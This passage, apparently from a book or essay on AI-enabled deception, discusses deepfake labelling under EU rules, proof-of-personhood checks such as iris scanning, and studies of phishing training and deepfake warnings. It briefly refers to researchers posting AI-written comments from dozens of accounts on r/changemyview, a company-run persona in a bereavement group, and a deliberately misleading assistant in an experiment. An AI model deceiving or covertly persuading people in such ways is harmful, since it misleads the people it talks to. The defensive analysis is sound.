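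The machine-readable marks that the EU requires identify what AI made rather than what a camera recorded. They help only if the developer adds them, they survive copying, and someone runs software to look for them. The European Commission therefore doesn't let organisations that publish deepfakes rely on these hidden marks alone. They must also add a label that people can see or hear.

Proof of personhood verifies that an account belongs to a real person, and ideally to only one. World, a project that OpenAI's Sam Altman co-founded, does this by scanning people's irises, and other proposals would use government documents. Some designs let people prove they are human without revealing who they are, but people still need an iris scan or a document check at the start, and those without documents may be excluded.

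Such a check would mainly limit how many accounts one person could run. The Zurich researchers posted on r/changemyview from dozens of accounts, and with one account per person they would have needed dozens of willing people. The check wouldn't have stopped any of those people from pasting in AI-written comments. The trafficked workers in scam compounds are real people and would pass too. The check also wouldn't have protected Anna, because the company that ran the bereavement group also ran Martin and would presumably have been in charge of the check.

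### Training and warnings

Most training tries to make people better at noticing fakes, and the results described earlier for synthetic faces and phishing emails are modest. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Grant Ho and colleagues sent ten imitation phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees of an American healthcare organisation over eight months. Employees who got training after falling for an email did less than two percentage points better than untrained ones. Most spent very little time on the training material.

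Warnings can change behaviour more, but they don't always improve people's judgement. John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow (2022) warned participants about deepfakes before showing them political videos. The warnings made people more likely to think that any video was fake, including real ones, and didn't help them pick out the manipulated ones. This fits Levine's findings about suspicion.

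Li, Dai and colleagues' prominent warnings about a misleading assistant may have worked in the same way, but their experiment had no honest assistant, so it couldn't show whether the warnings would make people distrust one. Researchers who test a warning therefore need to include honest messages and count how often people reject those as well as how often they believe misleading ones.

False alarms do less damage when people check a suspicious request by phone instead of refusing it. If Ruth doubts a genuine call from Daniel and rings the lawyer he names, using a number she looked up herself, she loses ten minutes and he still gets his bail. So it may be more useful to teach people what to do about a request for money than how to recognise a fake voice. An employer can require a call to a known number before every change of bank details. The accounts clerk then doesn't have to decide whether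 her finance director looked strange on a video call, and the finance director has no reason to take her call as an accusation.
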